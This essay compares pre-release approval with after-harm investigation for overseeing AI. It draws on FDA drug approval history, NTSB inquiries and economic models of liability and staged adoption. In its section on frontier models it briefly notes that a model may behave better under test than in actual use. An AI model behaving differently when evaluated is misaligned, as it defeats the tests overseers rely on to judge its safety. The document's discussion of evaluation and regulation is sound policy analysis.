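# Approval before release or investigation after harm: two ways to oversee AI

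## What approval and investigation each do

Governments oversee risky products and activities in two basic ways. They can require permission before anyone starts, or they can watch what happens and step in when something goes wrong. Lawyers call these ex ante and ex post regulation, but plainer names are prospective approval and retrospective investigation. Governments use both for road traffic. A learner must pass a test before driving alone, and the examiner can refuse the licence. After that, the state relies on speed cameras, crash inquiries, disqualification and the courts.

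Regimes for medicines, aircraft and banks also combine approval and investigation, and the debate is nearly always about how much to rely on each. Artificial intelligence has reopened that debate. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI regime modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell to Americans. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, observe that the comparison has mostly relied on vague metaphors, so it helps to define the parts of such a regime precisely.

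### Permission before the start

Approval in the strict sense, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, means that a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take it. Each such decision point is a gate, and one product can face several. In the United States, a drug company needs the FDA's clearance before it tests a new molecule on people. In Phase I trials, researchers look for basic toxicity in people without the disease. In Phases II and III, they measure safety and benefit in people who have it. After these trials, the company submits its dossier for permission to sell the drug. For an AI model, a regulator could place gates before training, before the developer's own staff use the model, or before public release.

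Required testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Officials need the results to decide, so they can dictate how firms run the tests. They also usually set a higher bar than a firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. A company with other drugs in development has a further reason to behave well, since it will soon be back before the same officials. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's deliberations, and the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* counts that burden among the lessons for AI, because without it the public or an enforcement agency has to find the harm first.

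Many rules apply before release without requiring approval. Registration gives an authority a list of products and makers. Disclosure rules oblige the maker to hand over test results or other documents. Executive Order 14110, for example, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results but gave no official the power to block a release. Under self-assessment, a maker checks its own product against a published standard and declares that it conforms. The European Union's AI Act provides for conformity assessments of high-risk systems, in many cases by the maker.

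Approval differs from these lighter rules in what happens if officials do nothing. A product that needs approval stays off the market, while one subject only to registration, disclosure or self-assessment goes on sale.

### Oversight after the start

Even a strict approval process misses some harms, because trials are small and short. Final-stage drug trials typically enrol several hundred to 3,000 people. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. The FDA's *Focus Area* page on product safety lists trial size, length of follow-up and choice of participants as reasons to keep collecting data after approval.

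That collection is called post-market surveillance. The regulator needs a way to receive reports and access to records that others hold. The FDA passively receives reports of suspected harms from doctors, insurers and drug companies. It also actively searches for harms through the Sentinel System, which draws on prescriptions and diagnoses for more than 300 million people. Both methods can point to a possible harm, but patients fall ill for many reasons, and the FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* warns readers not to assume that a drug caused the event in a report. Specialists have to determine whether it did. Their conclusions can lead to a new warning on the label or, according to *Assist With Monitoring Safety* from NCATS, a US government medical research centre, to a review of the approval itself.

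Incident investigation starts from one failure and works backwards to its cause. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in other modes. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, staff gather flight logs, maintenance records and interviews, reconstruct the sequence of events, determine a probable cause and publish a report. They aim to finish within 12 to 24 months. The board then issues safety recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and others, and has to persuade them to act.

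Such an inquiry depends on access. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) covers the board's access to wreckage and records, as well as civil penalties. Manufacturers and airlines can join an investigation to supply expertise if they sign an NTSB form agreeing to withhold nothing relevant. In return, under the NTSB rules, investigators do not determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead. The board is also independent of the Department of Transportation because, as the NTSB explains, it often has to examine the role of the department's own agencies in an accident.

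An inspector general investigates the government itself. One attached to a bank regulator, for example, audits the regulator's supervision, and looks at a failed bank mainly to learn what the supervisors missed. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) counts more than 70 of these offices in the US federal government. Inspectors general have direct access to their agency's records, can subpoena documents, and can take complaints from employees, whose identities they must protect. They audit, investigate and make recommendations, but cannot correct anything themselves. Twice a year they report to the agency head, who must pass the report to Congress unaltered within 30 days. The limit is seven days for reports of "particularly serious or flagrant problems." Their independence has limits. In 2025 President Trump removed a number of them without giving Congress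 the notice the law requires.

Somebody with authority has to act on the findings of surveillance, investigation and audit. Withdrawal power lets a regulator take a product off the market or restrict its use. This remedy is drastic and fairly rare. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) cites figures showing that, of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 16 left the market and 45 received a prominent "black-box" warning after approval. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA has less leverage after approval than before it, because the company no longer needs the agency's permission and the agency has to act against a product that is already earning money.

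Liability relies on the people harmed to sue, and a court can then order the company to pay compensation. The prospect of paying gives firms a reason to be careful. A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose internal documents, which regulators can sometimes use as evidence. But the claimant has to show that the specific product caused their injury, which the AI Now Institute considers a significant barrier in AI cases.

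### Wrongful release and wrongful refusal

Anyone who decides whether to approve a product can make two mistakes. Wrongful release lets a harmful product through, and wrongful refusal blocks or delays a good one. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, find the same two mistakes throughout government. A space agency, for example, can launch a doomed rocket or ground one that would have flown safely. The statistical labels "Type I" and "Type II" are best avoided here, because Carpenter and Ting call the approval of a bad product a Type I error, while Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it Type II.

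The harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. A patient injured by a bad drug can be identified, and has a medical record and perhaps a lawyer. A patient who dies while a good drug is still under review appears to have died of the disease. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market advocacy group FEE, places these deaths in an "invisible graveyard". Politicians respond to the harm they can see. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find a single congressional inquiry into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while the hearings criticising its approvals were too many for him to count.

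These critics of the FDA want faster approvals, but the asymmetry they describe does not depend on that view. Viscusi and Zeckhauser express it simply. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. Someone who only wants to stay alive should take it whenever *i* is greater than *r*. Someone who thinks it worse to die of the drug than of the disease multiplies *r* by an extra weight *w*, and takes the drug only if *i* is greater than *w* times *r*. If *w* is 1.5, a 15 percent chance of rescue only balances a 10 percent chance of death from the treatment. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set *w* at 1. They think the FDA gives too much weight to harms it might cause, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse.

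Wrongful refusals are sometimes visible. Patients with a serious disease may know that a promising drug is awaiting approval, and Carpenter and Ting note that disease advocacy groups may press for quicker approvals while consumer safety groups press for slower ones. Refusals are hardest to see for products with no organised supporters, including those that companies never develop because they expect a refusal.

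### Detection lag and irreversible harm

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, another critical account, describes wrongful release as "self-correcting" because the victims come to light and the authorities can respond. This is true only to the extent that someone notices the harm and that noticing it helps.

Detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and its discovery by someone able to act. An electricity meter that runs ten percent fast can overcharge a household for years before anyone checks it, but the supplier can fully remedy the harm by refunding the money with interest. Irreversible harm is damage that neither withdrawal nor compensation can undo. When a developer fells a 300-year-old oak, the whole street hears the chainsaw, so there is hardly any lag. The council can fine the developer the same afternoon, but the fine can't restore the tree.

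Harm that goes unnoticed, as with the meter, calls for better monitoring, while permanent harm, as with the oak, calls for a permit. Many serious risks combine the two, because the harm spreads unnoticed and is permanent by the time anyone finds it. Requiring approval before release helps with these risks only if tests can reveal the danger in advance.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The distinction between approval before release and investigation after harm is easy to confuse with a well-known one from political science, between "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) uses these terms for two ways Congress oversees government agencies. In police patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, on their own initiative, to find and discourage violations. In fire alarm oversight, they set up rules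 and procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and raise the alarm. The Congressional Research Service gives annual budget hearings as an example of police patrol oversight. Its example of fire alarm oversight is the 2014 scandal over long waits for care at veterans' hospitals, where press coverage and an inspector general's report prompted congressional investigations and a new law.

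Patrols are expensive because someone has to read the documents, commission the studies and hold the hearings, often to find nothing wrong. Alarms shift much of that cost to outsiders and direct legislators to problems that voters already care about. Legislators prefer alarms for these reasons, according to the argument summarised in Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process*.

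Patrols and fire alarms differ in who looks for problems, and either can be used before or after an activity begins. A committee that questions an agency about last year's performance is on patrol. The FDA's two kinds of surveillance both come after approval, but searching health records is a patrol, while waiting for doctors' reports is a fire alarm. Alarms can also come early, as when neighbours object to a planning application before building starts. A government that gives up approval can therefore still patrol after release instead of waiting for complaints. Where victims cannot easily recognise what has harmed them, patrols may be the only way to shorten the detection lag.

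### Frontier models and their tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models are usually expensive to develop, have "dual-use" capabilities that can serve good or harmful purposes, and pose risks to whole systems as well as to individual users. Their generality makes regulation harder because nobody can list all their uses in advance. A drug company applies for approval to treat a particular disease, but the same AI model may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions.

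Pre-deployment evaluation means testing what a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold, before release. Testers look for unwanted abilities as well as intended ones, such as whether the model can help someone build a weapon. In red-teaming, the best-known method, testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful or unexpected behaviour. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings, or let it act in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage.

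Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators use on banks. The comparison suggests a weakness as well as a strength, because testers tend to examine the disasters they can already imagine. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. Even a thorough evaluation is not an approval. If the developer picks the tests and no authority can refuse the release, the evaluation is self-assessment, or disclosure if the results go to the government.

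Comparing approval with investigation needs cases in which one of them worked, failed or replaced the other. Medicines have the longest record of both. American authorities replaced approval with lighter rules for medical devices and futures contracts. A bank failure and two air crashes exposed weaknesses in supervision and certification. The AI cases have the shortest record, since they date from 2025 and 2026. Choosing cases this way favours conspicuous events, because a company that drops a dangerous product when it expects a refusal leaves very little to study.

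## When economic theory favours each mode

Economists usually compare the two modes by asking who knows about a risk and whether they learn of it in time to act. Shavell (1983) set the terms of the comparison in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules that a firm must satisfy before it may operate. A safety rule is simpler than an approval because nobody has to judge evidence about an individual product, but the same considerations matter for both.

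### Shavell's four factors

The comparison turns on knowledge of the risk, the injurer's ability to pay, the chance that the injurer escapes suit, and administrative cost.

Firms usually know more about their own risks than officials do, which favours liability. A firm that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to use what it knows about its plant and products. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), assumes that officials know how much harm firms can do on average but cannot tell one firm from another. They therefore have to set one standard for all firms, and the best one is the level of care that suits the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous firms too little. Regulation can have the advantage if officials have studied a hazard that the whole industry underestimates.

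Liability gives a firm less reason to take care when the firm cannot pay for the harm or expects to avoid a lawsuit. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. A firm with assets *y* that faces a probability *q* of a lawsuit replaces *h* with *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. A firm that could do $100 million of damage, owns $20 million and has an even chance of escaping suit will therefore take the precautions appropriate to a harm of $10 million. Large companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for, and victims often fail to sue over health and environmental harms, which may be hard to trace or spread over many people.

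Courts can partly correct for the missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only half of injurers are sued, doubling the damages restores the right incentive, as Shavell notes in a later dictionary entry, *liability for accidents* (2008). But raising damages does not help if the firm has no money left to pay them.

Administrative cost also tends to favour liability, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while regulators must oversee careful firms as well as careless ones. But each lawsuit is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

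On balance, Shavell favours liability for ordinary accidents and direct regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment, and thinks practice broadly follows this pattern. Irreversibility is not one of the four factors, but it often matters through one of them, ability to pay, since irreversible damage may also exceed what any firm owns.

### Why governments use both

In Shavell's model, a government often does best by combining a safety rule with liability. The rule sets a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. The standard can then be lower than it would have to be without liability, which spares the safer firms some needless expense. Liability adds nothing if firms are so poor, or so unlikely to be sued, that none of them will do more than the rule requires.

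Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on bankruptcy or missing lawsuits. In their model, firms cannot predict how much care a court will require. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if the court later decides that it took too little care. A firm that takes care *x* therefore expects to bear *C(x)* + *A(x)R(x)*, where *C* is the cost of care, *A* is the expected cost of accidents and *R* is the chance that the court will require more care than *x*.

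Taking more care reduces a firm's accidents and improves its chances in court. If the firm is fairly sure what the court will demand, a little extra care greatly reduces its risk of liability, so it takes more care than society needs. If it has almost no idea, extra care hardly changes its chances, so it takes too little. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of a familiar standard and genetic engineering, then a new industry, as an example of an unpredictable one. A minimum safety rule helps in the genetic engineering case but makes matters worse where firms are already overcautious.

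Their most surprising result is that the minimum should be lower than the level of care society wants. Once a firm knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, it raises its guess about what the court will demand, and so takes more care than the rule requires. The result depends on firms revising their guesses and on perfect enforcement. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, treat its main claim as a conjecture and complete the argument for it. Kolstad and colleagues would rely on regulation alone where a lawsuit has no chance of success, which they suggest could happen when a harm is new and possibly catastrophic, or so thinly spread that victims do not notice it.

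Unpredictable courts can also deter firms from useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that a government can reduce this problem by setting standards in advance and shielding firms that comply from all liability or from part of the penalty. In their account, a rule imposed beforehand can increase activity because firms know what they must do to limit their liability.

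### Testing before release, learning after it

All these models are about how much care to take against a risk. With a new product, people may not know whether it is harmful, and the evidence arrives gradually. *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models this process, with new drugs among its main examples.

The product is either good or bad, and everyone assigns the same probability *q* to its being good. Before release, the firm pays for tests. The results are noisy but drift upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad, so *q* moves with them. After release, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different speed, and nobody has to pay for it directly, but the product does good or harm for as long as it stays on sale.

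A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would use three thresholds. They would abandon testing if *q* fell to *s*, release the product if *q* rose to *S*, and withdraw it if later bad news brought *q* down to *z*. Henry and colleagues show that *z* lies between the other two. Suppose *s* is 30 percent, *z* is 50 percent and *S* is 80 percent. The planner should keep testing a product at 40 percent, since testing harms nobody in the model and the results may be good, but the product should not be on the market. A product at 60 percent can stay on the market if it is already there, but otherwise the planner should test it further before releasing it.

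Without regulation, the firm in this model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same income from a bad product as from a good one. A regulator can correct this by controlling release and withdrawal, but it cannot make the firm keep paying for tests.

How strict the regulator should be therefore depends on who gets the benefits of a good product. If the firm captures most of them, it will test too many doubtful products, since it also collects the income from bad ones. The regulator should then keep the planner's thresholds for approval and withdrawal and use liability to discourage the excess testing. If most of the benefits go to other people, as with a vaccine that also protects those who never take it, the firm gives up too early on products worth pursuing. Liability would discourage it further. The regulator can keep it testing only by making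 approval easier and withdrawal less likely.

This is why Henry and colleagues conclude that approval, when it is used, should be lenient, with a threshold below the one the planner would choose. The planner's threshold may itself be high. The basic model assumes that test results are public and that harm stops as soon as the product leaves the market. If harm continued after withdrawal, the planner's threshold would rise, and even a lenient regulator might require a great deal of evidence.

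### When to promise not to look again

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) shows that a regulator who can reverse an approval is not always better off than one who cannot. One of its examples is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European authorities approved in 2014. Six years later the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that had approved it, sued Facebook for anti-competitive behaviour.

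In their model, nobody learns how a merger affects social welfare until it has happened, and undoing it then costs *k*. The regulator should block a merger in advance only if it looks harmful on average and *k* is above a certain level. Suppose a merger is equally likely to add 10 to welfare in its first year or to subtract 14, and that later years together count four times as much as the first. The average first-year loss is 2. After that year, the regulator can keep a good merger, which adds another 40, or undo a bad one. Approval is therefore worth 18 minus half of *k* on average, so the regulator should approve the merger if *k* is below 36. Greater uncertainty or a longer future raises that limit, because the regulator gains more from learning the merger's effect.

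But the firm also bears the cost of undoing the merger. If it expects a second review, it may decide not to merge, even when the merger would probably be profitable and good for the public. In that case the regulator does better by promising not to review the merger again, or at least to reverse only the worst cases. This promise makes sense only for activities that are worth allowing on average even if they can't be reversed.

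Firms may also behave better to avoid a second review, which strengthens the case for keeping the power to conduct one. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's limits on message forwarding in WhatsApp could be an example. But firms may instead make reversal more expensive, as Facebook may have done by integrating WhatsApp with its other services. This weakens the case for keeping the power, because a regulator who waits may find that *k* has grown.

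Scrutiny after release can discourage firms from looking for harms in their own products. In *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), a regulator can investigate only after a product reaches the market, while a firm can look for harms earlier by diverting resources from development. If the regulator would leave an unexamined product on sale, a firm that discovers a harm gains nothing and faces a fine. A regime that makes the regulator's later decisions efficient can therefore remove the firm's reason to look. Figueroa and colleagues find that getting firms to investigate may require distorting those decisions, for example by allowing bans without proof of harm.

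### Learning by waiting or by use

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision needs a stricter test than a comparison of average costs and benefits. Imagine a government that could dam a valley this year or next, but could never restore the valley once it was dammed. If a survey due within the year might show that the valley is worth more than the electricity, waiting has value because the government could still choose not to build. Economists call this option value, and it exists even if the government does not dislike risk.

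Option value favours delay only if waiting produces information. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, information comes from going ahead, so option value favours approval, provided that reversal costs are low enough. Two economic models of AI adoption differ on whether information comes from waiting or from going ahead.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting such technologies gradually. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector. It may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The odds of a disaster fall at a steady rate for as long as none occurs. A planner should therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extend the technology to others as confidence grows. Adoption is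 typically slow at first and speeds up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that slower adoption can be better when a technology is growing faster. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the potential losses grow along with the benefits. The benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with the very large ones still to come. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too quickly. If the government cannot tax each sector separately, they suggest prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

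All this assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and instead models learning through use, in which wider adoption makes any harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, a harmful technology also does damage of 50, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. If the chance of harm is 30 percent, adoption loses 5 on average in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the 70 percent chance of continuing safely is worth 6.3. Because this gain exceeds the first-period loss, the planner should go ahead, although a planner who ignored the learning would refuse.

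This result holds only if adoption is reversible. When it is not, Gans finds a precautionary motive like the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and partial adoption is often best. Even then, a somewhat pessimistic planner may want to allow a little use to learn from it. In a 2024 commentary for general readers, Gans recommends finding ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse.

Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. A laboratory test can show whether a chemical burns skin, but not how a new social network affects elections. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But their example of an irreversible harm, language models damaging learning in secondary schools, would be hard to discover without pupils using the models. Under Gans's assumption, wider use reveals a harm sooner, but it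 also means that more people suffer it.

### Releasing a little at a time

A limited release lets developers learn from use while exposing fewer people to possible harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies beta testing, in which a developer first gives an AI system to a small group of users. Testing on a larger group is more likely to produce useful information, but any harm is also greater. In the paper's model, developers choose too large a group, or skip the test, because they bear little of the harm to others and are more optimistic than the rest of society.

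That optimism is also why taxes and liability fail in this model. If developers and society agreed about the risks, making developers pay for all the harm they caused would be enough. But a developer who believes the product is safe does not expect to pay, so releases too much. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance and adjust it for each developer's optimism. But the regulator would need to know what developers believe, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried.

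Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator first either allow full release or require a beta test, then use the results of any test to decide between wider release and withdrawal. This policy achieves the best outcome according to society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and the regulator does not need to know what developers believe. If society's beliefs are too pessimistic, the policy will be too strict. The beta test must also be reversible, because if early users can do permanent damage, the results will come too late to prevent it.

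More than 50 financial regulators run "sandboxes", in which firms test products on a limited number of customers. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines how to design a sandbox when the regulator does not know how the firm learns, and finds that the sandbox needs a hard limit on use. Without one, a firm may keep receiving just enough good news to continue, even though a regulator with the same information would stop.

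### An invented example

In an invented example that combines these considerations, a product has a useful life of 12 months and provides society with a benefit of 10 a month. It has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 50 a month until monitoring detects the problem at the end of month 3 and the authority withdraws it.

With immediate release and monitoring, a harmless product is worth 120, and a harmful one loses 40 a month for three months, or 120 in total. If one product in ten is harmful, the average value is 0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 120 = 96.

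Now suppose the authority requires a three-month test, which catches 80 percent of harmful products and wrongly blocks 10 percent of harmless ones. Products that pass have nine months left, with the same monitoring. The value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 120, or 70.5. The test prevents an average of 9.6 in harm, but the delay reduces benefits by 27 and the wrongful refusals reduce them by another 8.1.

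Irreversible harm can change the answer. Suppose that releasing a harmful product also causes an immediate, one-off loss of 500. The test now wins, unless it is a poor one:

| Policy | No irreversible loss | Irreversible loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Release with monitoring | 96 | 46 |
| Test that catches 80 percent | 70.5 | 60.5 |
| Test that catches 50 percent | 66.9 | 41.9 |

The better test reduces the chance of releasing a harmful product from 10 percent to 2 percent, so it is worth using once the irreversible loss exceeds 25.5 divided by 0.08, or about 319. For the weaker test, the threshold is 582.

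Much of the value lost to testing comes from the product's short life. If the product's 12 months began only on release, the 80 percent test would be worth 94.8, almost as much as immediate release, and an irreversible loss of just 15 would justify the test. This ignores any loss to people who have to wait.

The example also leaves out limited release. Suppose the authority lets a tenth of users have the product for three months, and this reveals any harm as reliably as full release would. If the irreversible loss shrinks in proportion to the number of users, this pilot is worth 77.5, more than any policy in the table. But if any harmful release, however limited, causes the whole loss of 500, the pilot is worth only 32.5, less than any of them.

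The example's other simplifications could favour either side. It assumes that the test costs nothing, that the firm cannot fix a rejected product and try again, that monitoring never fails, and that the firm does not change its behaviour in response to the rules. It also treats the 10 percent chance of harm as known, though for a new product that figure may be little more than a guess. If the true figure were 1 percent, the loss needed to justify the better test would rise from about 319 to about 4,700.

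## Drug approval: what the gate prevents and what it costs

The invented example used made-up figures for how many bad products a test would stop, how many good ones it would block and how much would be lost through delay. Economists have tried to measure these things for medicines. The United States has one of the longest records, because companies there have needed the FDA's permission to sell a new drug since 1938.

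### Two disasters and two laws

Before 1938, federal law required little more of a medicine than an accurate label. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a sweet but poisonous solvent. The company did not test the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

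The following year, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The gate was weaker than today's. As Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not reject it within 60 days.

In September 1960 the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical reviewer, an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly asked for more for over a year, despite pressure from the company seeking approval. Each request restarted the 60-day review period. In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. At least 17 were American, because the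 company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it described as clinical trials.

Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was a success for the approval system, but she did not know that the drug caused birth defects. Her main worry was nerve damage in adults. The delay kept the drug off the American market until evidence of the more serious harm, birth defects, arrived from countries that had allowed its sale.

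Congress then unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. They ended automatic approval and required companies to submit animal results and a trial plan before giving a new drug to people. Companies also had to prove that the drug worked through "adequate and well-controlled" trials. The FDA usually took this to mean at least two trials, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026). The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but the disaster created enough support in Congress to pass a law that went well beyond the problem thalidomide had exposed.

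### From animal tests to a decision

A company still begins by testing a compound on animals. It then applies for investigational status, which allows it to test the drug on people unless the FDA objects within 30 days. The FDA's guide for the public gives rough figures for the three phases that follow:

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70 percent |
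| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33 percent |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 percent |

Multiplying the figures in the last column suggests that about six in 100 drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. The company then submits its dossier to the FDA, which aims to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

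The trials take much longer than the decision and cost far more. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for one pivotal trial, meaning a trial that the approval depends on. They put the average time to bring a drug to market at well over seven years.

In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, and by the mid-1970s fewer than one in ten did, according to the estimates that Grabowski and colleagues collected. The higher failure rate could mean that the rules introduced in 1962 stopped more drugs that didn't work, or that they made more good drugs too expensive to finish developing.

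### The missing drugs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the 1962 amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a model that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected the model past 1962 and attributed the whole shortfall in new drugs to the amendments.

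American companies introduced 233 new drugs in 1957–1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman concluded that the amendments halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one and imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

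Losing 150 drugs would matter little if most of them did not work. Peltzman checked ratings by hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. This evidence is the weakest part of the case against the amendments. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of those were combinations or variants of older drugs, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the FDA's finding makes it hard to believe that there were almost no ineffective drugs for the efficacy rule to remove.

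Critics also doubted that the amendments caused the whole decline. FDA officials argued that scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Others pointed to better and more expensive toxicology, which companies might have adopted anyway. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide itself had made doctors and companies cautious. He told a congressional hearing that fewer risky drugs would have entered development even if the FDA had done nothing.

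In 1978 Grabowski and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the United States with Britain, which introduced a safety review in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Scientific exhaustion and fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States.

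Their regression makes the same comparison more formally. Let *N* be the number of new drugs, *E* the research spending behind them and *t* the years since 1960. For the years after 1962, the fitted equation amounts to

log(*N*/*E*) = constant − 0.85 − 0.15*t*

The 0.15 is the annual rate of decline in Britain, which represents the effect of everything except American regulation. The 0.85 is the additional drop in the United States after the amendments. This means the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by *e* to the power 0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the model gave figures as low as 1.8. On these estimates, regulation accounts for more than a third of the decade's total cost increase. Peltzman was therefore right that the amendments had a large effect, but probably wrong to attribute the whole decline to them.

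The British comparison probably underestimates the effect of regulation, because it treats all of Britain's decline as unrelated to regulation, even though Britain had tightened its own rules and its companies also sold to Americans. But the baseline is thin, since the British data cover only two years before the amendments. The study also measures only what new drugs cost to develop. If the extra spending kept useless drugs away from patients, some of it was worthwhile.

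Patients waiting for a treatment to be approved may also use unproven ones outside the FDA's control. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that any accounting of the FDA is incomplete unless it includes these substitutes. Slow approval can expose patients to the kind of risk that approval is meant to prevent. Mulligan's example is the 2020 approval of COVID-19 vaccines, where speed improved health and changed the course of the whole economy.

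### Faster reviews

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is a cleaner test of the harm delay causes, because it shortened the FDA's reviews without removing the trials. Companies agreed to pay fees, which the agency used to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA committed to deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

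Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of the 1992 law and its renewals. They valued earlier access at $14 billion to $31 billion for companies and consumers together, and converted this into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to unsafe drugs. This upper limit assumes that the law caused every safety withdrawal since it took effect and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

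The lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss. In dollars, the gap can be much smaller. A related paper by Philipson and Sun estimates the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

These results are good evidence that the old reviews were too slow, though the method is probably biased towards faster approval. It estimates a drug's benefit from its sales, so a popular drug that barely works counts as a success. It also counts harm only from drugs that later left the market, but many harmful drugs stay on sale with a stronger warning.

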